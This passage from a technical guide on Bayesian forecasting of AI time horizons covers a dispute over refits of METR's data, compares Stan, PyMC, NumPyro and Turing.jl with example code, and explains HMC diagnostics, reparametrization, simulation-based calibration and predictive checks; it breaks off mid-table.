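*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which also compares trend shapes, refits the data in Stan using an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which a system has an 80% chance of solving a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

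Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and β is 1, so its chance of success on a typical task of t hours is 10 / (10 + t). Its typical 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. Now suppose half of all tasks are as hard for AI as typical tasks five times longer, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks five times shorter. On 2.5-hour tasks, the system succeeds at 44% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones, an average of 70%. Its average reaches 80% on tasks of about 1.2 hours, or about 20 minutes if the factor is 20 instead of five. At 10 hours, the two halves average exactly 50% with either factor, so the 50% horizon is the same whether it is defined by typical tasks or by the average over all tasks.

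In the Stan refit, the most recent system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, had an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones. METR's figure was 42 minutes. According to the post, METR had measured performance on typical tasks and so overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold. Assuming exponential growth, the expected date for an 80% horizon of one month was February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones.

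Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task and never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so differences in difficulty already make the curve shallower. Noisy task lengths flatten it further, so Kwa expected that removing the noise would raise the 80% horizon above METR's figure, not lower it to 5 minutes.

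Barry agreed that the random-task definition was the right one. His own Bayesian model used it and produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems, which he thought was partly due to how he had selected the data. He suspected that the Stan refit had counted noise as variation in difficulty, because it used a single parameter for all the variation around recorded length, including errors where METR had only estimated a task's length. Barry had handled those tasks separately and calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

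The refit's author conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong, but maintained that METR's curve didn't match either definition exactly. The author added that the 5-minute figure was correct only if the recorded human times were accurate.

Barry's research note includes a more direct test, a local regression that estimates the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, without assuming a logistic curve. Before any correction for noise, this method put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 67 minutes, compared with 70 from METR's logistic curve. That result is hard to reconcile with a random-task horizon of only 5 minutes for the model's predecessor. The tenfold gap therefore probably came from the refit's assumptions, although the correct figure could still be well above METR's.

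The author expected 80% horizons to depend heavily on the prior until someone models the human times with all the available data. Timing several people on each long task would help most. The spread of their times would show how noisy the task's recorded length is. An AI system's unexpected failures on a task timed this way would be evidence that the task is unusually hard for AI.

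## Choosing among Stan, PyMC, NumPyro and Turing.jl

Stan, PyMC, NumPyro and Turing.jl can all fit the trend, hierarchical and measurement-error models described so far. Given the same model and data, and enough draws, they produce the same posterior. The choice mostly affects how much work it takes to write, run, check and maintain the model.

| | Models written in | Recent version | How the model runs |
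|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | Its own language, called from R, Python or Julia | 2.39.0 (May 2026) | Compiled C++ |
| PyMC | Python | 6.4.0 (November 2026) | Numba by default, with C or JAX as options |
| NumPyro | Python | 0.22.0 (by November 2026) | JAX |
| Turing.jl | Julia | 0.49.0 (by November 2026) | Compiled Julia |

### One trend model in two languages

The program below fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon and forecasts one future year. In Stan, it looks like this:

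```stan
data {
  int<lower=0> N;
  vector[N] year;
  vector[N] log2_horizon;
  real new_year;
}
parameters {
  real a;              // level at year 0
  real b;              // doublings per year
  real<lower=0> s;     // scatter around the trend
}
model {
  a ~ normal(0, 5);
  b ~ normal(2, 1);
  s ~ normal(0, 1);    // half-normal, because s > 0
  log2_horizon ~ normal(a + b * year, s);
}
generated quantities {
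  real forecast = normal_rng(a + b * new_year, s);
}
```

The NumPyro version is a Python function, followed by the commands that run it:

```python
import numpyro
import numpyro.distributions as dist
from numpyro.infer import MCMC, NUTS, Predictive
from jax import random

def trend(year, log2_horizon=None):
    a = numpyro.sample("a", dist.Normal(0, 5))
    b = numpyro.sample("b", dist.Normal(2, 1))
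    s = numpyro.sample("s", dist.HalfNormal(1))
    numpyro.sample("y", dist.Normal(a + b * year, s), obs=log2_horizon)

mcmc = MCMC(NUTS(trend), num_warmup=500, num_samples=1000)
mcmc.run(random.key(0), year, log2_horizon)
draws = Predictive(trend, mcmc.get_samples())(random.key(1), new_year)
```

Each `~` line in Stan's model block adds a term to the logarithm of prior times likelihood rather than drawing a value, and the sampler works with the total. If a forecaster accidentally wrote the line for `b` twice, Stan would count its prior twice, shrinking the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.71. NumPyro would stop with an error because it requires every random quantity to have its own name.

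Bob Carpenter, one of Stan's original developers, discusses this difference in his 2025 blog post *It's a JAX, JAX, JAX, JAX World*. PyMC and NumPyro represent a model as a network of random quantities, so they can run the same program forwards to simulate data. The last line of the NumPyro code does this for the forecast, and a similar call without the posterior draws gives a prior predictive check. In Stan, the user has to write the simulation separately and keep it consistent with the model block.

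Stan's approach is more flexible in return, because the user can write any density, including one that doesn't correspond to a simulation. PyMC also allows this, but Carpenter notes that its automatic predictions then stop working. Turing models are Julia functions that use `~` much as the pseudocode in earlier sections does.

### Samplers and discrete unknowns

All four languages offer the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that decides for itself how far to travel before each new draw. It needs gradients, so it can't directly sample an unknown that takes only separate values, such as the month in which a growth rate changed. If there are 24 candidate months, the program can instead sum over them:

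p(y | θ) = Σₖ p(k) × p(y | θ, k), for k = 1 to 24

Stan users write this sum themselves. NumPyro does it automatically when the number of possibilities is finite and manageable. PyMC can use simpler random-step methods for the discrete unknowns, but only with its own, slower sampler. Turing can also combine different samplers within one model.

The amount of computation needed for summing depends on the model's structure. Suppose each of 20 benchmark scores may be inflated because the questions leaked into training data. If each leak affects only its own score, the program can sum over each one separately, which takes 40 terms. If the leaks depend on one another in arbitrary ways, it may have to sum over all 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

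Stan (2026) added another method, the embedded Laplace approximation, in version 2.39.0. It suits models with many normally distributed unknowns, such as the 120 monthly values of a growth rate that drifts slightly over ten years. The method approximates the integral over these values, so the sampler only has to explore the few parameters that control the drift. Stan's developers caution that the approximation may work badly with some likelihoods.

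### Differential equations

Epidemic models often use differential equations, and so does Kwa's model of AI research automation. The sampler has to solve the equations again each time it tries new parameter values. If each draw requires solving them 15 times, 1,000 draws require 15,000 solutions. That takes two and a half minutes at 10 milliseconds per solution, but over four hours at one second per solution.

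Turing's main advantage here is access to Julia's large collection of differential equation solvers. SciML's *DiffEqBayes.jl* lets users define the equations once in Julia and fit them with either Turing or Stan. Stan has its own solvers, and NumPyro's *Releases* include a predator-prey example. PyMC lists the SunODE add-on as much faster than its built-in solver, so SunODE is probably a good first choice for PyMC users with a large system of equations.

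### Compile time and model size

Stan translates each model into C++ and compiles it, which can take tens of seconds. A sampler twice as fast would save only one second on a small trend model that samples in two seconds, but five hours on a model that samples for ten hours.

Compilation time matters more when a forecaster refits a model many times, for example to test how it would have performed at 50 earlier dates. Stan keeps the data separate from the compiled program, so the model needs to be compiled only once. JAX compiles code for arrays of a particular size, so adding one observation normally forces it to recompile. NumPyro users can avoid this by padding the data to a fixed length and masking the unused entries.

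Graphics processors (GPUs) have a fixed cost of their own. They do many calculations at once, but starting each batch takes time. Consider an invented example in which one gradient takes:

- 5 microseconds plus 0.05 per observation on an ordinary processor
- 200 microseconds plus 0.001 per observation on a GPU

The ordinary processor is about 32 times faster than the GPU with 25 observations, but the GPU is about 42 times faster with a million. They are equally fast at about 4,000 observations, so the ordinary processor would be faster for the 1,324 scores behind the original Epoch Capabilities Index. A GPU can still help with a small model if the forecaster runs hundreds of chains on it at once.

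NumPyro is the most direct choice for a GPU because JAX compiles the whole sampler for it. PyMC can also run models through JAX. Stan has more limited GPU support through OpenCL, a standard for programming GPUs. *Release of CmdStan 2.26.0* extended this support. JAX is fast, but it makes loops and branches that depend on the unknown parameters hard to write, so a model with an iterative calculation inside it may be easier to write in Stan or Turing.

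### Why parametrization can matter more

Neighbouring draws resemble each other, so 1,000 draws usually give a less precise estimate than 1,000 independent ones would. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate a given quantity with the same precision. A useful speed comparison reports effective samples per second for a named model on named hardware, and whether the time includes compilation.

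Many published speed comparisons give only rough figures. Carpenter (2026) reports in *Nutpie* that the nutpie sampler is usually twice as fast as Stan's sampler on Stan models and PyMC's samplers on PyMC models. Adrian Seyboldt of the consultancy PyMC Labs wrote nutpie in Rust, but Carpenter attributes the entire speedup to how it learns the mass matrix, which rescales the unknowns so that one step size suits them all. The speedup is about the same for Stan and PyMC, so it isn't a reason to prefer either.

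Rewriting the model can bring a larger improvement. NumPyro's documentation uses a well-known dataset on coaching for a school admissions test, with an estimated effect and standard error for each of eight schools. The hierarchical model has the same form as the one for AI developers' growth rates:

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

When τ is small, every θ has to be close to μ. When τ is large, they can spread out. A step size that suits the wide region is too large for the narrow one. The non-centred version describes the same model with different unknowns:

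zⱼ ~ Normal(0, 1), and θⱼ = μ + τ × zⱼ

The sampler now explores the z values, whose prior width doesn't depend on τ. With 1,000 draws in each case, the results for τ were:

| | Original | Non-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size for τ | 91 | 489 |
| Sampling error in the mean of τ | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Divergences | 19 | 0 |

The effective sample size per draw grew 5.4-fold, but the gain per second could be larger or smaller. Taking 5.4 times as many draws from the original version wouldn't be a safe substitute, because divergences are a warning that the sampler may be missing part of the posterior.

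Non-centring helps when each group has little data, as with developers that have released only a few systems, but the original version can be more efficient when each group has enough data to constrain its θ tightly. A benchmark that uses the same parametrization everywhere may therefore rank the languages differently from one in which an expert tunes each model.

Shared test problems allow fairer comparisons. Posteriordb, a database of models and datasets, now has 73 PyMC implementations and 57 sets of reference draws, according to *Posteriordb v. 1.1.0 released*. A developer can use the reference draws to check that a fast sampler also gives the right answer.

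### The CDC's move from Stan to JAX

Carpenter reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced older Stan code with JAX code and was building a library of reusable parts. The models forecast disease from wastewater measurements and other data. Carpenter attributes the change to Stan making code hard to reuse, though the agency's own explanation may differ.

The trend model above shows why. Suppose several disease models need the same component for reporting delays. In Stan, the component's data, parameters and likelihood belong in different blocks, so a programmer has to insert code in several places in every model. Stan functions can hold the calculations, but they can't declare new parameters. In NumPyro, a single Python function can contain the parameters, their priors and the calculation, and any model can call it. Turing similarly lets one model be used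 inside another.

This is a good reason for an agency that maintains many related models, but a weak one for a forecaster with a single 20-line program. Elizaveta Semenova gave a different reason at the Stan community's 2024 conference, saying she had switched to JAX through NumPyro because it scaled better. Carpenter thinks the biggest obstacle to switching is hardware, since most Stan users probably don't have the GPUs on which JAX runs most efficiently.

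Carpenter expects JAX to keep replacing Stan in the most demanding applications, but he also expects people to use Stan for a long time, just as some still use BUGS. He suggests that writing models directly in JAX may be easier than using NumPyro. Writing directly in JAX removes a layer of software, but the forecaster then has to write the predictive simulations that NumPyro provides.

The choice of language is also becoming easier to reverse. *Walnutpie version 0.0.1 release* announced a sampler that accepts models written in Stan, PyMC, NumPyro, JAX or plain Python. In May 2026, Carpenter pointed to a project by the PyMC developer Thomas Wiecki that uses AI to translate PyMC models into Rust, with a reported speed-up of 3 to 7 times. A forecaster can check such a translation by computing the log of prior times likelihood in both programs at several parameter values. The difference between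 the two results should be the same at every value.

### Updates that can change old results

PyMC 6.0.0 came out on 13 May, and its release notes (PyMC, 2026) list two changes that could confuse someone rerunning an old forecast. The default credible interval went from 94% to 89%, which makes the reported range for a normal posterior 15% narrower even though the posterior is the same. PyMC also now uses nutpie by default if it is installed, so the same script can use different samplers on two computers. Setting the interval and the sampler explicitly avoids both problems.

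Turing changes faster, moving from version 0.42.9 in March (Xu, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *TuringLang/Turing.jl*) to 0.49.0 by November. Under Julia's conventions, an increase in the second number of a version below 1.0 signals changes that may break existing code. Version 0.45.0, for example, changed the default format of the sampler's output. A talk at JuliaCon (2026) described a two-year redesign of Turing's modelling layer, almost from scratch, that improved performance. TuringLang's *The Turing Language* says the project is grant-funded and has limited capacity for maintenance, and it advises users to archive their exact package versions and random seeds.

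NumPyro's developers also warn of bugs and changes to its interface. Stan's language changes less, but its team is small too. In *Planning the 2.40 release*, Stan's developers proposed a September date for the next version, then expected a delay because of problems moving their test system. Stan and PyMC are the safer choices for users who want help with a model. In *What's a generative model?*, Carpenter, who has used both projects' forums, describes them as friendly and fairly busy.

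### When a forecaster needs none of the four

A straight-line trend with normal errors has an exact formula. If s is the estimated scatter around the line, n the number of systems and x̄ their average release date, the standard error of a forecast for a new system released at date x is:

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

For 11 systems released at equal intervals over two years, with a scatter of 0.5 doublings, a forecast for one year after the last release has a standard error of 0.71 doublings and a 90% range of a factor of about 2.5 either way. A Bayesian model with flat priors on a, b and the logarithm of s gives exactly this range. Davidson's calculation of the chance of AGI also needed only a formula. A grid is enough for most models with one or two unknowns.

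Maximum likelihood with a bootstrap (refitting to resampled data) is often enough for a curve with a few parameters and plenty of data, as in METR's time-horizon estimates. It is less reliable for hierarchical models with few groups. In the eight-schools data, the maximum-likelihood estimate of τ, the standard deviation of effects across schools, is zero, which would give every school the same effect. The posterior mean of τ in NumPyro's example is about 4, because the data are compatible with a wide range of values.

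Higher-level tools cover many of the remaining cases. brms, a package for R, generates and runs Stan code from a short formula, and Bambi does a similar job in Python using PyMC. Both accept this hierarchical trend model for AI developers:

```
log2_horizon ~ year + (1 + year | developer)
```

The part in brackets gives each developer its own level and slope and partially pools both. The forecaster still has to check the priors. By default, brms gives the average slope a flat prior, which can't be simulated from, so the forecaster has to choose a proper prior before running a prior predictive check. If the forecaster later wants to add something that the formula can't express, brms can print the model's Stan code as a starting point.

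| Project | Sensible first choice |
|---|---|
| One linear trend, normal errors, little prior information | Exact regression formula |
| A curve with few parameters and plenty of data | Maximum likelihood with a bootstrap |
| Standard regression across developers or benchmarks | brms in R, Bambi in Python |
| Unusual likelihood, moderate data, code that should keep working for years | Stan |
| Custom model in Python with frequent predictive checks | PyMC |
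| Many models with shared parts, or very large data and a GPU | NumPyro |
| Complicated differential equations, or a team that already uses Julia | Turing.jl |

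## Running the sampler and reading its warnings

Every number in a fitted forecast comes from the sampler's draws. A sampler that misses part of the posterior can still return a smooth histogram and a plausible median, so the results may not reveal the error. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), many failures leave signs that the software can report.

### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves

HMC moves through parameter values like a ball rolling over a surface whose height at θ is −log(prior × likelihood), so more probable values lie lower. A ball released at rest would roll towards the lowest point and explore little of the rest of the posterior, so HMC first gives it a random push. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) compares this push to the sideways momentum a satellite needs, in the right amount, to orbit a planet rather than crash into it.

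Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a random momentum p for each unknown from a normal distribution.
2. Follow the ball's path for several "leapfrog" steps of size ε.
3. Accept or reject the end of the path by comparing the total energy H at the start and the end.

For a single unknown, a leapfrog step consists of three updates:

p ← p + (ε/2) × (slope of the log posterior at θ)

θ ← θ + ε × p

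p ← p + (ε/2) × (slope of the log posterior at the new θ)

The energy and the acceptance probability are:

H = −log(prior × likelihood) + p²/2

P(accept) = min(1, exp(H at start − H at end))

The posterior for g in the first example, the number of doublings per year, was about Normal(2.73, 0.29). Starting at g = 2.5 with a momentum of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the path runs as follows (leaving out a constant in H):

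| Leapfrog steps | g | Momentum | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 1.21 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.27 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 1.18 | 0.814 |
| 4 | 2.98 | 0.95 | 0.822 |

The ball speeds up as it approaches the most probable value and slows down after passing it. If the simulated path were exact, H would never change and the sampler would accept every proposal. Here, numerical error raises H by 0.002, so the sampler accepts the proposal with probability 99.8%.

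With one unknown, random steps would do nearly as well as HMC, but HMC's advantage grows with the number of unknowns, D. In *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, Hoffman and Gelman (2011) estimate that the computation needed for an independent draw grows roughly as D^(5/4) for HMC and D² for random steps. Going from 10 unknowns to the 254 in the earlier METR example would therefore multiply the computation by about 57 for HMC and 645 for random steps.

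### What the software tunes

HMC needs a step size and a number of steps. If the path is too short, successive draws are close together. If it is too long, the ball rolls back towards its starting point, which wastes computation. In the example, the momentum turns negative by the seventh step.

The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) chooses the path's length by extending it by 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, each time picking at random whether to go forwards or backwards. It stops when the path starts to double back, then picks the next draw from the points it has visited. Hoffman and Gelman point out that a sampler that simply ran forwards until the path doubled back might not converge to the right distribution, because its paths wouldn't be reversible.

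The software sets the step size during a warm-up phase, typically 1,000 iterations, which it then discards. Stan adjusts the step size until the average acceptance probability is near a target, 0.8 by default. It also estimates the mass matrix, which rescales the unknowns so that one step size suits them all. Warm-up can't help when the right step size differs from one part of the posterior to another.

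### What each diagnostic detects

The thresholds below are for final results, and mostly follow Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems*.

| Diagnostic | Failure it detects | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Chains that disagree with one another | Below 1.01, with at least four chains |
| Bulk effective sample size | Too little information about the centre of the posterior | At least 100 per chain |
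| Tail effective sample size | Too little information about the 5% and 95% points | At least 100 per chain |
| Divergences | Regions too sharply curved for the step size | None after warm-up |
| Tree depth | Paths cut off before they turn back | Few or none; mainly a matter of speed |
| Energy (E-BFMI) | Slow movement into heavy tails | Above 0.3 |

While a forecaster is still trying out models, Stan considers an R-hat below 1.1 and an effective sample size above 20 often sufficient.

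**R-hat** compares several chains that started from different places:

R-hat = √(total variance / variance within chains)

The total variance in R-hat includes the differences between the chains' means. For long chains, an R-hat of 1.01 corresponds to a standard deviation among these means of about 14% of the standard deviation within a chain. The older threshold of 1.1 allowed 46%. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) showed in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the older statistic had other weaknesses. For example, it stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions of a simulation in which one of four chains had only a third of the others' variance. Their version uses ranks instead of raw values and catches this failure by also comparing the chains' distances from the median.

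**Effective sample size** falls as neighbouring draws become more alike:

ESS = N / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here N is the number of draws and ρₖ is the correlation between draws k iterations apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9 and it decays geometrically, 4,000 draws have an effective size of about 210. With an effective size of 400, the simulation error in a posterior mean is 5% of the posterior standard deviation, which is usually negligible. But the estimated probability of an event with a true probability of 1% would have a standard error of half a percentage point, so forecasts of unlikely events need many more draws.

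**Divergences** occur when the leapfrog steps become unstable. For a normal posterior, this happens if the step size is more than twice the standard deviation. In the example, the limit is 0.57. With a step size of 0.7, H rises from 0.8 to 12, then 166, then 2,218. Stan flags a divergence once the error in H exceeds 1,000, which happens here on the third step.

**Tree depth** is the number of times NUTS has doubled the path. The default limit of 10 allows about 1,000 steps, and reaching it triggers a warning. *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors* (Vehtari, 2021) produces this warning by fitting a straight line to summer temperatures from 1952 to 2013. With the calendar year as the predictor, the intercept is the temperature in year 0, so any change in the slope requires a much larger change in the intercept. Subtracting 1982.5 from every year cut the time per chain from 1.3 seconds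 to less than 0.05. A trend in AI capability has the same problem if the program uses calendar years for release dates.

**E-BFMI** compares how much the energy H changes from one iteration to the next with how much it varies overall. H barely changes along a path, so only drawing a new momentum can change it much. If the changes between iterations are small compared with the overall variation, the sampler may not reach the tails.

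A warning often points to a fault in the model. Vehtari fitted a logistic curve without priors to ten data points in which every failure had a lower predictor value than every success. An infinitely steep curve fits such data best, so the coefficients reached around 10³⁰ and beyond, with an R-hat of 3.1 and hundreds of divergences per chain. Normal priors with a standard deviation of 10 removed all the warnings. METR's success curve would have the same problem if an AI system solved every task under two hours and failed every longer one.

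### The funnel in the eight-schools data

Hierarchical models are especially prone to divergences. In the eight-schools data from the previous section, the estimated effects of coaching range from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. When τ, the standard deviation of the schools' true effects, is small, the true effects are close together. A plot of the posterior for any one school's effect against log τ therefore looks like a funnel that narrows as τ shrinks.

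For a school with a standard error of 10, and with the average effect μ held fixed, the standard deviation of the school's effect θⱼ is:

1 / √(1/10² + 1/τ²)

This is 7.1 when τ is 10 but 0.1 when τ is 0.1, so the largest stable step differs by a factor of 71. The sampler therefore mostly stays out of the neck, misses small values of τ, and overestimates the average of τ.

In a Stan case study, Michael Betancourt fitted the model in its original (centred) form and then in the non-centred form, which samples standard normal zⱼ and computes θⱼ = μ + τ × zⱼ. He ran a single chain each time. The true posterior mean of τ, estimated from a long, reliable run, was 3.58.

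| | Centred, 700 draws | Centred, 10,000 draws | Non-centred, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of τ | 4.50 | 3.82 | 3.49 |
| 2.5% point of τ | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Effective sample size for τ | 70 | 376 | 6,083 |
| R-hat for τ | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Divergences | 12 | 299 | 26 |

The short run overestimated τ by about a quarter, and its R-hat barely indicated a problem. Running the chain longer improved the estimate of the mean, but the 2.5% point shows that the chain still hardly explored the neck. The divergences revealed the problem even in the short run, and they clustered at small values of τ.

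Raising the target acceptance probability from 0.80 to 0.99, which reduces the step size, let the centred sampler go deeper into the neck, but the number of divergences stayed nearly constant. In the non-centred version, the 26 divergences were scattered across the posterior, and raising the target to 0.90 eliminated them. Stan's guidance is therefore to try a better parametrization or stronger priors first, and to raise the acceptance target only as a last resort.

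How much this bias matters depends on the forecast. The average effect for the first school was 6.2 points in both long runs. But a forecast for a ninth school, or for an AI developer with no releases yet, depends directly on τ, so if τ is too high, the forecast range is too wide.

Switching to an older sampler would remove the warnings but not the problem. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (Betancourt and Girolami, 2013) found that even in the centred form, HMC was at least ten times as efficient as random steps or Gibbs sampling.

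### When the original form is better

The table shows why precise data favour the centred form. It gives the standard deviation of the quantity that the program samples, θⱼ or zⱼ, again with μ held fixed:

| Standard error of the group's data | Form | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Centred | 0.10 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 10 | Non-centred | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | Centred | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
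| 0.1 | Non-centred | 0.71 | 0.01 | 71 |

Precise data fix θⱼ whatever τ is, so the posterior for θⱼ in the centred form has an almost constant width. In the non-centred form, zⱼ must equal (θⱼ − μ)/τ almost exactly, which ties it tightly to both μ and τ. Few real posteriors span such a wide range of τ when the data are precise, so the last row exaggerates the difficulty, but the non-centred form is still harder to sample in this case.

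In their survey of HMC methods, *Sampling the Funnel*, Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) note that neither form is adequate on its own when some groups have much more informative data than others. AI developers are likely to differ in this way. A program can use the centred form for developers with long series of releases and the non-centred form for the rest.

### Two solutions in the four-axis capabilities index

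A posterior can also have several separate peaks, or modes. HMC rarely crosses the improbable region between two distant modes, so each chain explores whichever one it reaches first. In Vehtari's toy model with two modes, there were no divergences, and tree depth and energy were fine. Only an R-hat of 1.7 and an effective sample size of 6 revealed the problem. If each of four chains is equally likely to reach either mode, all four will end up in the same one 12.5% of the time, and then R-hat and effective sample size will look normal too.

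The four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built in PyMC in August 2026, shows how this can affect a forecast. Each benchmark has four positive weights, which set how much it depends on each of a system's four abilities. The index also includes groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as test-takers. The developers then extrapolated when the best AI systems would overtake each group.

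Models like this invite multiple solutions because the data only constrain a weighted sum. With two axes, the sum is:

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂

Suppose a system has abilities of 2 and 1 on two axes, and a benchmark weights both at 1, so the weighted sum is 3. Now add half of every system's second ability to its first, and subtract half of every benchmark's first weight from its second. This system's abilities become 2.5 and 1, and the benchmark's weights become 1 and 0.5. The sum is still 2.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3, and every other predicted score stays the same. But the first axis now measures something different, so an AI system could overtake a group of people on it at a different date. Requiring positive weights limits such changes without ruling them out. Swapping two axes also leaves every score unchanged, but that only changes their labels.

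Sparse data make the problem worse. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six per test-taker. Without further assumptions, the chains split between two different sets of axes. The developers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and added a prior expectation that each new release in a family improves on the last. With these changes, all ten runs agreed on what the axes meant, but four still placed the human groups and 18 AI systems differently.

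The six majority runs placed leading AI systems above the average human on abstract puzzles, while the other four placed them still below. On long practical tasks, the majority runs predicted that AI would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. The other four placed the human groups lower and predicted that AI would pass all of them soon. The two solutions fit the scores equally well, but their crossing dates differed by months to years.

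The developers disclosed the split in their summary and published both sets of dates, but they took their headline dates from the majority alone. The share of six runs in ten shows how often the starting points led to that solution, not how probable the solution is, because a narrow, tall mode may attract few chains yet hold most of the probability. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of that frequency, since six in ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths.

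A report should give the dates from both solutions side by side, the number of chains that found each, and the priors that removed the other solutions. It should average the dates only with weights that don't depend on the starting points. The prior that new releases improve needs particular attention because the forecast extrapolates improvement over time. Where a recent system has few scores on an axis, part of its apparent progress comes from that prior. For this reason, the developers left one axis, based on older question-answering tests, out of the forecasts.

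### Simulation-based calibration

Betancourt stresses that clean diagnostics are necessary but not sufficient for trusting the draws. A stronger test is to fit data for which the forecaster knows the right answer. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, by Talts and colleagues (2018), sets out the procedure:

1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with those values.
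3. Fit the model to the simulated data and take L roughly independent posterior draws.
4. Count how many of those draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If the computation is correct, the true value and the posterior draws come from the same distribution given the simulated data, so every rank from 0 to L is equally likely. A pile-up of ranks at both ends means the fitted posteriors are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

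If a forecaster fitting g enters the measurement's variance, 0.09, where the program expects its standard deviation, 0.3, the posterior will be far too narrow. R-hat and the other diagnostics will show no problem, because the sampler explores the wrong posterior without difficulty. Simulation-based calibration would reveal the error, because 62% of the ranks would fall in the lowest 5% or the highest 5%, instead of the expected 10%.

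The test finds this mistake only if the simulator doesn't share it. If PyMC or NumPyro simulates the data from the fitted program, the typing error affects both the simulated data and the fit, so the ranks are still uniform. Writing the simulator separately makes the test more informative.

The whole histogram can show problems that the average rank and interval coverage miss. *Generative Modeling* (2025) applied the test to an approximate method for fitting an Ebola model, with 2,000 simulated epidemics and 500 posterior draws for each. The average rank was close to the expected 250 for every parameter, and the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. But the ranks of three parameters were clearly not uniform, and a fourth was borderline.

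The main drawback is the time spent refitting the model. A thousand fits take about half an hour at two seconds each, but a week at ten minutes each. Forecasters with a slow model can run fewer repetitions, which will still expose large errors like the one above.

A model can pass every test in this section and still be wrong. The tests check whether the software computed the posterior the model implies, and simulation-based calibration uses data that the model generated. An exponential trend fitted to a capability that is levelling off can have an R-hat of 1.00, no divergences and uniform ranks, and still forecast badly. Detecting this problem requires comparing the model with real data.

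## Testing a fitted model against data

The most direct way to compare a fitted model with real data is to simulate new datasets from the model and see whether they resemble the observed one. This procedure, called a posterior predictive check, has four steps:

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate a dataset with those values, of the same size and structure as the real one.
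3. Compute a chosen feature of the simulated data, such as the largest value.
4. Repeat for many draws and see where the real data's value falls among the simulated ones.

If T is the feature, y the observed data and y′ a simulated dataset, the posterior predictive p-value summarises the result:

p = P(T(y′) ≥ T(y) | y)

A value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely reproduces the feature.

METR typically has each AI system attempt each task eight times. If the attempts were independent, a system with a 90% chance of success on a task would get the same result all eight times in 43% of cases, and one with a 50% chance would do so in fewer than 1%. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, under a fitted model with independent attempts, about 60% of system-task pairs should have the same result on every attempt. The actual share was 83%. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together,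 so they contain less information than the model assumes. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, for instance, eight attempts provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a model that treats them as independent will produce intervals that are too narrow.

### Choosing what to compare

*Bayesian Workflow* recommends checks that are likely to fail if the model would give misleading answers to the most important questions. Features that a model reproduces automatically make poor checks. For example, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon will match the average horizon almost perfectly, whether or not the trend is straight. For a forecast, the average distance of the five newest systems from the line is a more useful check, because the forecast extends that end of the line.

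Gabry and colleagues advise checking features of the data that don't correspond to any parameter in the model. Their air pollution models used normal distributions, which have parameters for the centre and spread but none for asymmetry, so the researchers checked skewness. A single regression line for the whole world failed this check completely. A hierarchical model that grouped countries by their measured pollution came closest to the observed skewness.

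### Why a check on the fitted data is lenient

A posterior predictive check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. An unusual observation pulls the fit towards itself and so looks less unusual afterwards.

In a constructed example, 11 AI systems are released at equal intervals, with a known scatter of 0.5 doublings around a straight trend. The newest system is 1.5 doublings above the line fitted to the other ten. Including it in the fit raises the end of the line by almost half a doubling, so the system is only 1.0 doublings above the new line. The probability of a result at least this high is 3.7% under the line fitted with the newest system and 0.7% under the line fitted without it.

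Tesso and Vehtari explain in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) that posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around one half even when the model is correct. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) says that they can therefore miss faults in a model. Such a check gives strong evidence against a model that fails it but only weak support for one that passes.

Testing the model on data left out of the fit avoids the problem. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) reports experiments in which this detected wrong models more easily than posterior predictive checks did. But setting data aside leaves less for the fit, which is a serious drawback when there are only a few dozen AI systems. Cross-validation reduces this drawback by fitting the model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time.

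### Scoring a probabilistic forecast

A held-out test needs a score for each prediction. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table shows the expected score for three forecasts:

| Forecast | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
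|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
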